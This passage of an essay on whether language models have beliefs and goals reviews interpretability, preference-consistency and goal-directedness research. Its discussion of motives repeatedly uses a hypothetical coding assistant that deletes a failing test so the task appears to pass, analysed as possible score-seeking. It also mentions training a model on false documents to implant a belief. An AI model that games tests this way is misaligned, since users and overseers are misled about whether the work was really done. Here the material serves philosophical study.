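However, a bag of heuristics has far fewer parts than a set of separate rules for every problem. A few thousand neurons handle most of the half a million or so additions in which the numbers and the answer all lie between 0 and 1,000. Each neuron responds to many problems and supports many answers, so each is, in a small way, an intervening variable. Whiten's method of counting links compares one variable with a full set of rules, and these networks fall somewhere in between. The result also comes from models that are small by today's standards, and Nikankin and colleagues note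 that they chose the types of pattern based on what humans can recognize.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. When they applied the same search to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it produced the correct law every time.

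We would expect this pattern from separate rules, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses a different makeshift law for each sample. Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. First, planets in the simulations don't affect one another, so a planet's path contains very little information about its mass, but the force on it depends on that mass. The network may therefore have lacked information that no shared variable could have supplied. Second, when predictions are poor, a search for formulas can find a different one in each sample even if the network is making the same complicated mistake in all of them.

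Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello bear more directly on intervening variables. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If a network has a variable for the board, it should give the same answer for both sequences after a little training on some new task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 on this test after learning to predict Othello moves and 0.71 without having learned anything about the game. When Vafa and colleagues trained other networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one.

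Link counting helps explain this. Predicting the next move requires only one kind of output from the board, a list of legal moves, so a variable for the full board saves no links. A network trained on ordinary text has to use the same fact in recipes, arguments, exam answers and code, so it should be more likely to learn a shared state. None of Vafa's main experiments used language models, and their results from networks trained on a single narrow task may not apply to language models.

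### One concept under many questions

The best evidence for shared states in a language model comes from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which mainly studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in a given layer's activations would most raise the chance of the model producing that word then or later, on average over a thousand texts. This gives each word a direction in the activations, and researchers can measure how strongly that direction is present.

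Gurnee and colleagues then took questions such as what the capital of France is, which language most people there speak and which continent it is on, and swapped the France direction for the China direction in the same way for each. In the example they give, the model answered every question as if it were about China. If the model had a separate route from the word "France" to each answer, there would be no reason to expect one swap to redirect them all.

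The results were less consistent across the full set of trials, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 exchanges for each. The answer that fit the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures came where the original concept had been only weakly present, so the method may have missed how the model represents some concepts, or the model may handle them in another way.

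The exchange also works for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is present before it answers. Exchanging that direction for the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, the exchange succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a single example across languages, the model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", and exchanging the English directions for "big" and "long" changed its Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

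While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order at successive layers. This is compatible with the bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic, because many small rules could produce the number 21, and a shared state could then carry it to the next step.

But most of these exchanges change what a question is about, not what the model believes about it. When France is replaced with China, the model answers "Beijing" because it already has that fact about China. The exchange shows that several facts share a representation of the country, but it doesn't show whether the fact that Paris is the capital is itself stored once. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method, which can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present but not how the model connects them. The model would have to connect them to believe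 that spiders have eight legs.

### Holding the variable fixed

Some of their other experiments come closer to beliefs because they concern a conclusion the model has drawn about the text it is reading. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish that never mentioned its language. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about the passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. It also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language, and gave francs instead of pesetas as the old currency.

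When asked to continue the passage, though, the model wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers inserted a French sentence, it still detected the change of language. Across eight passages, the exchange altered nearly every report and inference but hardly affected the other two tasks. So one variable can't explain everything the model does with the language of the passage. The researchers did not change the activations on the passage itself, and the model may have used those to continue the text.

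Chimpanzee researchers could change only what the subordinate saw, and Sober had to assume that the subordinate's belief screens off the situation from the action. With a language model, researchers can test this assumption in two ways. They can keep the prompt the same and change the candidate variable to see which outputs change with it. They can also keep the variable the same and change the prompt or other activations. If the output still changes, something is affecting it without going through the variable.

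Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this second check. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that suggested the same intermediate concept in different ways, then split the result into word directions and everything else. Swapping the word directions for those of another concept changed the answer to match in 61% of trials, although they made up only about 10 to 15% of the variation in the activations. Swapping everything else did so in 28% of trials. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's word directions at their original values, so most of the apparent rival route had passed through the variable.

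Interventions also have weaknesses. An exchange can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. The method also picks directions by their effect on the words the model will produce, so it isn't surprising that these directions control what the model reports. The spider result is more informative because the concept exchanged is not the answer. Exchanging it also took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer did.

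The same reasoning suggests how to test the belief about cakes. Researchers could ask the model the plain English question before and after training it on the false documents, and look for a small set of activations that restores the answer 350°F when copied from the original model into the trained one. They would then hold those activations at the original model's values while asking in Spanish and Chinese, and for estimates, code and corrections. If the answers in all 16 combinations went back to 350°F, one state would be carrying the fact. If only direct answers in English did, the rest would depend on other associations. The set has to be small because copying every activation at a late layer would restore the old answers on either hypothesis.

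### Where the case for one variable is good

The case for attributing beliefs is strongest for conclusions a model draws from the prompt, such as which animal a question describes or which language a passage is in. In these cases, altering one internal state changes the model's answers to several questions, and holding that state fixed blocks most of the other influences the researchers tested. This intervening variable covers what the model reports and infers, but not everything it does with the same information.

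For facts that a model has learned in training, the evidence for a shared state is indirect. A plausible fact learned from thousands of varied documents affects so many different tasks that it is hard to believe separate associations alone are responsible. But Slocum and colleagues' main experiments don't compare languages or hold a candidate state fixed while the task changes. It is reasonable to expect a shared state for such facts, along with some direct associations that bypass it.

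A fact that contradicts much of what the model already knows is a poor candidate for attributing a belief. The model that uses the inverse cube law and then rejects it may have one weak belief or two competing ones, and we can't tell which by counting links. Facts implanted by editing are even poorer candidates, since the model doesn't infer most of their consequences.

So a researcher has to argue for each belief separately and say which outputs the intervening variable is supposed to explain. Even a successful argument leaves open whether the variable should be called a belief.

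## Whether counting links supports attributing goals to a language model

Most goals lead to very different actions depending on what someone believes. A person who wants to stay dry, for example, takes an umbrella only if she expects rain. This makes most goals harder to attribute by counting links than thirst, the original example of an intervening variable. Thirst is closer to a goal than to a belief, but a thirsty rat in a laboratory can do only a few things about it, and the experimenter knows what the rat has learned about the bar and the water.

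### One action, many explanations

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, started from the idea that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. We therefore can't infer either the belief or the desire from its behavior without already knowing the other. We can always make a proposed desire fit the behavior by changing the belief. For example, if an animal screams when an eagle appears, we could say that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle drop dead.

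Bennett thought two things protect us from such absurdities. An animal's beliefs depend on its surroundings and on what its senses can detect, and researchers can check both. Its desires are also fairly stable, or change for reasons we can find out, such as the animal having just eaten. So we can test a desire we attribute today against what the animal does tomorrow. Bennett argued that evolution has left no animals whose basic desires change rapidly without any outward sign.

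With these protections in place, he made an argument much like Whiten's. If one sight always makes an animal give an alarm call, a single behavior rule explains the call. But dozens of different sights, sounds and smells might lead to the same call and have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator. It is then better to suppose that the animal wants its companions to be safe and thinks a predator is near.

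Counting links doesn't support this conclusion, because the call is the only output. The argument is stronger if the animal also calls at signs of a predator it has never met.

### What is missing for language models

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* applies the same reasoning to language models. We can often work out a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With animals, researchers can usually assume that the desires have to do with feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. Nobody has a similar list for language models. One candidate goal is reducing the error measured during training, but a model need not represent that goal, just as animals don't think about spreading their genes.

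We often don't know a model's beliefs or its desires. Its beliefs change with the prompt much more easily than an animal's do with its surroundings, and the model may treat a description of a situation as a request to play a role.

When a model only holds conversations, it is unclear even what counts as an action. We catch a person in a lie when her actions contradict what she told us. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have two statements and no obvious reason to treat either as showing what it really believes. Bennett left language out of his account. He argued that we can recognize an utterance as meaningful only because we can learn what the speaker thinks and wants in other ways, and we have few other ways to learn this about a chatbot.

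Studying models that act, such as coding assistants, makes their actions clearer but leaves their goals and beliefs uncertain. Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a program that fails a test, and the assistant deletes the test. It may want a high score and think only failing tests lower it, or it may want to help the user and think the test is out of date.

However, researchers can sometimes choose what a model believes, which is much harder with a chimpanzee. They can put a claim in the prompt, or train the model on documents that treat the claim as true, as with the false oven temperature. If the assistant stops deleting tests after learning that the score counts deleted tests as failures, that is evidence that it was pursuing the score.

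### A goal or a list of rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between goals and rules into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* when they predict its outputs directly from its inputs, and as an *agent* when they predict them from a goal. They borrow some examples from Daniel Dennett. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than a goal of reaching the ground does, because the goal doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe as wanting to win, even if it only reacts to the current position, because the alternative description is an enormous list of numbers.

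The method starts with even odds between the two descriptions, calculates how probable the observed behavior is under each, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule. A description that allows many patterns of behavior has to spread its probability among them, so it gives less to any one pattern. In effect, this penalizes a description for having many separate rules.

In an invented example, a shopping assistant chooses between two offers 12 times and takes the cheaper one each time. The agent description allows four goals, all equally likely in advance: spending as little as possible, fast delivery, good reviews and low emissions. Each of the last three fits only half of the assistant's choices. The device description has a separate rule for each kind of product. Neither description specifies how reliably the assistant follows its goal or its rules, so every rate from 0 to 100% is treated as equally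 likely in advance. The probability that n choices all go one particular way is then 1/(n + 1).

If the goal is to spend little, the probability of the 12 choices is therefore 1/13. Multiplying by the one-in-four chance of that goal gives 1/52, and the other three goals add almost nothing to this. If there are instead separate rules for six kinds of product, with two choices for each kind, the probability is (1/3)^6, or 1/729.

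| Kinds of product | Choices of each kind | Probability of the choices, given a goal | Probability of the choices, given separate rules | Probability that the assistant is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1/52 | 1/49 | 49% |
| 4 | 3 | 1/52 | 1/256 | 83% |
| 6 | 2 | 1/52 | 1/729 | 93% |
| 12 | 1 | 1/52 | 1/4,096 | 99% |

The assistant makes 12 choices in every row, but the case for attributing a goal to it gets stronger as the choices become more varied. Link counting is right in this respect, because one goal accounts for every new kind of product, whereas the device description needs another rule for each one.

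But the assistant may instead have one broad rule, to take the offer with the lower number after the dollar sign. If this is one of four equally likely broad rules, and the other three also fit half of the choices, the device description makes the 12 choices exactly as probable as the agent description does. To tell the two descriptions apart, we need offers for which the goal and the rule would lead to different choices, such as one with a lower price but a high delivery charge.

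Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device description, each move depended on the triangle's last move and on what was directly in front of it. Under the agent description, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of each path's probability under each description, so a lower score means a better fit.

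| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| In circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable if the triangle has a goal. An inefficient route can also be good evidence of a goal if the balloon is hard to reach.

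The last path looks like the work of a device unless we allow the goal to change. But if goals could change freely, some sequence of goals would fit any path, so Orseau and colleagues assigned each change a low probability. Bennett relied on stable desires for the same reason. Nobody knows how often we should expect a language model's goal to change from one prompt to the next.

The grid calculation also simplifies the problem by assuming that the triangle has correct beliefs about where the walls and balloons are. A triangle with mistaken beliefs might head for a balloon as directly as it could and still look like a device.

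### A goal or chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction that assumes it wants cheese also gives that direction a probability of 80%. This prediction gives the mouse's actual choices an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

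The score is zero for any goal the system can't affect, and lower for goals that are easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the best possible route scored lower because doing well no longer required such specific choices.

This measure differs from link counting because it compares a goal with chance rather than with rules. The shopping assistant would score 12 × 0.69, or about 8.3, in every row of the earlier table. It would score the same if it had 12 unconnected rules that happened to favor the cheaper offer. So a high score shows that the system's choices serve the goal, but not that a single state in the system represents it.

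The score also depends on what we allow the goal to be about. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing that, so MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little by scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes. The goal would have to concern some effect of the text, such as whether a program runs.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse, for example, may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. No finite number of observations can narrow the possibilities to one goal.

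Even so, we could test many of the variations they list. We can swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first and see whether it still runs to the cheese. The results would rule out some goals, even if they couldn't single one out. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more than this, since they describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals.

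Rajcic and Søgaard also object that such measures can confuse not wanting something with not being able to get it. A language model may fail at a task for either reason. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a later method by Everitt and colleagues that deals with this by first measuring what a system can do in simpler tasks, then working out how well it could do if it used those abilities fully.

### One ranking of 500 outcomes

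In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals in language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. They then tested whether one *utility function* could explain the answers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the model should prefer the outcome with the higher number. Because the answers vary, they gave each outcome an average utility and an amount of random variation around it.

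The simplification is much greater than in the example of thirst. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so a separate preference for each pair would need that many numbers, whereas the utility function needs about 1,000. The utility function also rules out cycles, in which a model usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that settled each pair by tossing a coin would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of triples in the largest models.

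Some of their other tests involve beliefs. They offered models lotteries with stated odds. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their odds. They also wrote 20 scenarios in which one state could lead to another. Larger models tended to value the first state according to where it was likely to lead, but this pattern disappeared when the stated odds were unrealistic. This is what we would expect if a preference combined with a belief about consequences.

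These results are better evidence of a single variable than most of the chimpanzee experiments provide. But nearly all of them come from one kind of output, a choice between two descriptions. By Whiten's standard, the same utilities should also guide other kinds of behavior. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. However, these answers are still stated preferences, and the model gives up nothing by stating them.

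The answers may also depend on how the researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. This keeps them from counting a habit of picking the first option as a preference, but it makes the habit look like indifference between the two options.

### More than one ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a stricter test of the assumption of a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four sets of 50 items, using four wordings, both orders and random labels. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life.

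The inconsistencies remained even when Chawla and colleagues looked at a single wording and order at a time. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B's choices fit no single ranking. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

However, their statistical test counts both cycles and cases in which a model prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers A to C less strongly than it should. The test assumes that the random variation is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it differ. If the model's answers about A vary a lot, a single ranking can produce such a case. For example, A might beat C only 65% of the time while B, which ranks below A, beats C 92% of the time. So the test doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' version of a single ranking unless the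 violations are real cycles.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. The weights they estimated correspond to nearly five equally common rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B in the car dilemmas, but only one for Gemma 4 31B. People's pooled answers correspond to about 2.6. A single ranking was enough in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task. In the rest, a mixture of rankings usually predicted the answers to new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

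When asked questions of fact about city size, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This suggests that its beliefs about Denver are unstable, not that it sometimes wants Denver to be large. Unstable beliefs might also produce several rankings of people to save, because the model's judgment about what will happen to them may vary. Its answers about whom to save therefore can't separate unstable goals from unstable beliefs.

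These seven models are fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more consistent in more capable models, so the largest models of 2026 might show less of this. Their study also compared more varied outcomes, and it is easier to be consistent when the options are very different, such as a pet parrot and a war, than when they are similar, such as two jokes.

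### Preferences that don't affect the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities affect a second kind of behavior. They estimated seven models' utilities for government policies and for saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them.

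Each model then wrote essays, summarized grant proposals, reported on technical failures and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model ranked highly, and the other named one it ranked low. A panel of three other models compared the two pieces of work without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

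| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An appeal to work hard or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" as a description of the model | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could produce better work and the judges could recognize it, but the preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices aren't evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other settings.

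One way to resist this conclusion is to argue that the models may not have believed that any sponsor existed, or that better work would change anything. Zhou and Ackerman have a partial answer. When the prompt promised to fund something harmful, the work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when the prompt promised nothing, so the models didn't simply ignore the promise. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a learned reluctance to help with anything that sounds harmful could explain this result without any belief in the sponsor.

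Another difficulty is that in three of the four sets, both outcomes involved saving lives. A person who would rather save whales than frogs might still work equally hard for either. This objection isn't decisive, because the preferred outcomes also did no better than no outcome.

The utilities seem to extend somewhat beyond forced choices. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. That suggests a variable that guides what a model recommends but not how well the model performs, whereas we expect a person's goal to affect both.

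### Testing a motive

One striking action that a tool-using model takes by itself is poor evidence that the model has a goal, even though people are most tempted to attribute goals in such cases. Bennett pointed out that we can interpret a single episode only by guessing what would happen on other occasions. He agreed that some anecdotes about chimpanzees feel like signs of sophisticated thought, but he thought firm evidence must eventually replace this impression, and that getting it would probably require experiments.

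A long record of one episode is only slightly better. The coding assistant that deletes a failing test may have taken hundreds of steps, but they all follow from the same prompt, and each depends on the ones before. They are more like 12 choices of one kind of product than 12 choices of different kinds. To find out why it deleted the test, we would have to change the task and run it again. Here is what three explanations predict:

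| Explanation | We say the test is up to date | We say the score counts deleted tests as failures | The same fault produces a different error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a high score and thinks only failing tests lower it | Deletes the test | Keeps the test | Deletes the test |
| It wants to help and thinks the test is out of date | Keeps the test | Deletes the test | Deletes the test |
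| It has a habit of deleting tests after a particular error message | Deletes the test | Deletes the test | Keeps the test |

The three changes together are enough to identify the explanation if each affects only the belief we meant to change, but no single change is enough. A real assistant might change other beliefs as well. For example, if it learns that deleted tests count as failures, it might infer that the user wants to keep them, and then a helpful assistant would also keep the test. We could check this by asking it in a separate run what the user wants, although we would have to interpret that answer too.

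These experiments still measure only one action. An assistant that wants a high score should also choose easier tasks when it can, write code that works only on the cases the tests cover, and leave faults unfixed when no test detects them. A separate habit could explain each of these actions, but each habit would need its own history in training.

A single broad habit of getting rid of error messages would explain more of the links. We could distinguish this habit from the goal of raising the score by giving the assistant a way to raise its score when there is no error message, or by showing it an error message that has no effect on the score.

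When explanations predict different behavior, as these three do, it is better to run the experiment than to presume that one is right. Many researchers would instead assume a habit until someone proves otherwise. Bennett accepted such a rule for years before deciding that it was only practical advice. He thought it works for animals because most minds on our planet happen to be fairly simple, and that it might be bad advice on another planet. We have no comparable record for language models. Small models that do arithmetic with many partial rules give us a reason to take habits seriously, but a much larger model may work differently when it spends hours on a task.

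## When an intervening variable counts as a belief or a goal

Suppose researchers find a variable in a language model that links many different prompts to many different responses. Before deciding whether it is a belief or a goal, they have to decide what it means for the model to contain that variable.

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed that psychologists used the term "intervening variable" for two different things. Some variables only summarize observed relations, as a wire's electrical resistance summarizes how much current a given voltage will produce. Others are supposed to be real but unobserved things, like electrons in physics. They proposed keeping the name *intervening variable* for the first kind and calling the second kind *hypothetical constructs*.

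If the observed relations hold, a summary of them is correct, and the only question left is whether it is convenient. A hypothetical construct could still be wrong, because it has "surplus meaning". For example, thirst as a summary exists if the table of causes and effects is proportional, but someone who adds that thirst is a dry throat could be mistaken even though every measurement fits.

MacCorquodale and Meehl's main example was *habit strength*, a quantity that the psychologist Clark Hull calculated by multiplying four factors. The factors depended on the number of rewards, their size, their delay and the timing of the signal. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that these factors can be grouped in 15 ways. Each grouping gives different intervening variables but the same predictions, so the data can't support Hull's grouping over the others.

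Counting links justifies an intervening variable only as a summary of the data. Nine statements about thirst can be reduced to six whatever is going on inside the rat. The summary is still an empirical claim, because the measures it groups together could disagree. MacCorquodale and Meehl note that a physicist can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it moves a needle, and that no definition guarantees that the two will agree. The same is true of drinking and bar-pressing as measures of thirst, but their agreement wouldn't prove that a single state inside the rat causes both.

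By these definitions, the variable that Whiten posits in a chimpanzee's mind is a hypothetical construct, because he makes a claim about how the animal stores information. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought such a construct should at least be compatible with the findings of the next lower science. They objected to the Freudian idea that libido flows and gets dammed up, because the nervous system has no fluid-filled pipes. They expected neurology to become relevant to most such claims only "some day", but with language models, researchers can already examine a model's internal states. When they swap the direction for France with the one for China and several answers change together, they have evidence that a shared state exists, not just that the answers fit a pattern.

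Calling that state a belief adds more surplus meaning. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France has a state that is about Paris, and takes what that state represents to be true. Changing several answers at once doesn't establish either.

### A non-mental twin for the model's belief

Lurz's method for constructing a behavior-reading counterpart to a mindreading hypothesis also works for a language model. The starting hypothesis is that the model believes a claim, p. Because the model learned from text, the counterpart replaces this belief with a fact about texts that could have produced the same state. It says that the model marks p as what a text of this kind would assert. If p is the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, both hypotheses link the state to the same questions, estimates, code and corrections. Both posit an intervening variable but disagree about what it stands for,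 as do the strong and weak readings of Whiten's proposal.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a similar worry about truth probes trained on a model's activations. A probe might be detecting what sounds reasonable, or what experts widely believe, since these mostly coincide with the truth in the statements researchers use. Some early probes clearly did detect something other than truth. Friedman and Duede recount that Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on affirmative statements, and that Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these probes failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark then found a direction in larger models that worked across different sets of statements, and they could use it to change whether a model treated a statement as true.

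These later results rule out the crudest alternatives to "true", but they can't rule out "widely believed by experts", because researchers usually rely on experts to decide which statements to label as true.

To distinguish a belief from its twin, we need inputs for which they predict different states:

| Situation | A state that marks what the model takes to be true | A state that marks what this kind of text would assert |
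|---|---|---|
| A claim that Mars affects people's tempers appears in an astronomy textbook and then in a horoscope | Marks the claim as false both times | Marks it as false in the textbook and true in the horoscope |
| A manual says that a function sorts lists. The model runs it, gets an unsorted list, and then has to finish the manual | Changes from true to false | Stays true |

Researchers would have to measure the state itself, since a model that takes astrology to be false can still write a horoscope. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticize a text. It behaved much as the twin would predict, because solutions and critiques assert different things.

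Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a view close to the twin, that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on content but can't create it. They argue that the view can explain how a model produces new text, because the text may inherit its meaning from what people wrote. The view has more trouble explaining how a model refers to something new. For example, a coding assistant might find a fault in a user's program, name it, and later report fixing it. If nobody has written about that fault before, the report can't have inherited its subject from anyone.

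The twin's defender can reply by making "a text of this kind" more specific. Once the function has returned an unsorted list, the phrase might mean a text by a careful programmer who has just seen that list. But if the defender keeps narrowing the phrase, it eventually means whatever an accurate writer with the model's evidence would produce. The twin then changes whenever a belief would and has the same effects.

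At that point the dispute is only verbal. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. In English, airplanes fly but submarines don't swim, and this difference reflects English usage rather than fluid mechanics. The dispute is more than verbal if the network has one state that changes with the kind of text and another that changes only with the evidence. The second is then the better candidate for the model's own belief.

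### Being predictable as a believer

Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to predict what it does. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains Daniel Dennett's version. A pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, for example, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and a shape called a glider travels across it. We can predict where the glider will be without calculating every cell. If attributing beliefs to a system is similarly useful, Dennett thinks it has them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

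Link counting matters most for interpretationists. If one belief predicts a model's responses more efficiently than many separate rules do, that is close to what they mean by the model having the belief. A twin variable that predicts the same responses just as efficiently is not an objection to their view, because they count it as another description of the same pattern.

The best argument for interpretationism is that we already attribute beliefs to others without examining their brains. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of an advanced alien species that contacts us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they had the kind of cognitive structure that produces conscious experience.

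One objection is that too many things would count as believers, including, on some versions, even a thermometer. *AI Wellbeing* therefore distinguishes *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough, from *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds background conditions. Link counting helps to exclude the thermometer even without those conditions. A thermometer has one input and one output, so positing a belief adds a link and predicts nothing new.

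A table of stored replies to every possible conversation could behave exactly like a person while consisting entirely of separate rules. Pure interpretationists have to accept that it would have beliefs. Nobody could build such a table, but a model with 16 separate associations about cakes raises the same question on a small scale. As long as all 16 agree, attributing one belief to the model predicts its answers well. If further training changes only some of them, the attribution no longer predicts the answers well. So even an interpretationist has a reason to find out how many separate states the model has.

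People who want to predict behavior without committing to a theory of belief sometimes speak of *quasi-beliefs*, states that meet the interpretationist's definition of belief whether or not they are really beliefs. This concept is enough for predicting a model, but it doesn't settle when an intervening variable counts as a belief or a goal.

### Conditions on an internal state

Other philosophers think a belief must be an internal state with particular properties. Friedman and Duede report four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024:

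- *Accuracy*: the state is correct in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically with the system's other states of the same kind.
- *Uniformity*: it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: it helps to produce what the system does.

These conditions exclude the table of stored replies and allow for beliefs that a model never expresses. They also explain why beliefs are worth having, since a system with accurate beliefs that guide its actions will tend to succeed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They say, in a passage that Friedman and Duede quote, that behavioral evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". We do have that access to the numbers in the network, but the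 twin shows how hard it can be to tell what those numbers represent.

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) belongs to the same line of research, which looks for *propositional attitudes* in AI systems. These are attitudes toward a claim, such as believing, hoping or fearing that it will rain. To find one in a network, researchers have to identify both the claim and the attitude. A direction for "spider" represents only part of a claim. A truth direction might supply the attitude, but researchers would still have to show which claim the model applies it to.

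Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't clearly exclude the twin. It can be accurate, because reliable texts are mostly true, and coherent, because texts of one kind mostly agree with one another. We have also assumed that it guides the output. The uniformity condition excludes the twin only if the state must stay the same across kinds of text as well as across subjects. That requirement seems worth adding, because someone who believes that astrology is false doesn't stop believing it while reading a horoscope.

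Friedman and Duede consider a different rival to belief, which the philosopher Michael Bratman called *acceptance*. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action. A lawyer preparing a defense might accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent. But it depends on what is at stake in a given context, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede think that probes are too crude to tell the two apart. They recommend first studying how a model behaves as researchers vary its training, instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation.

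They model this on a criticism of neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. One of its examples is about electric fish, which sense objects in the dark by distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish catch prey, they learned that prey produce much more localized signals. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

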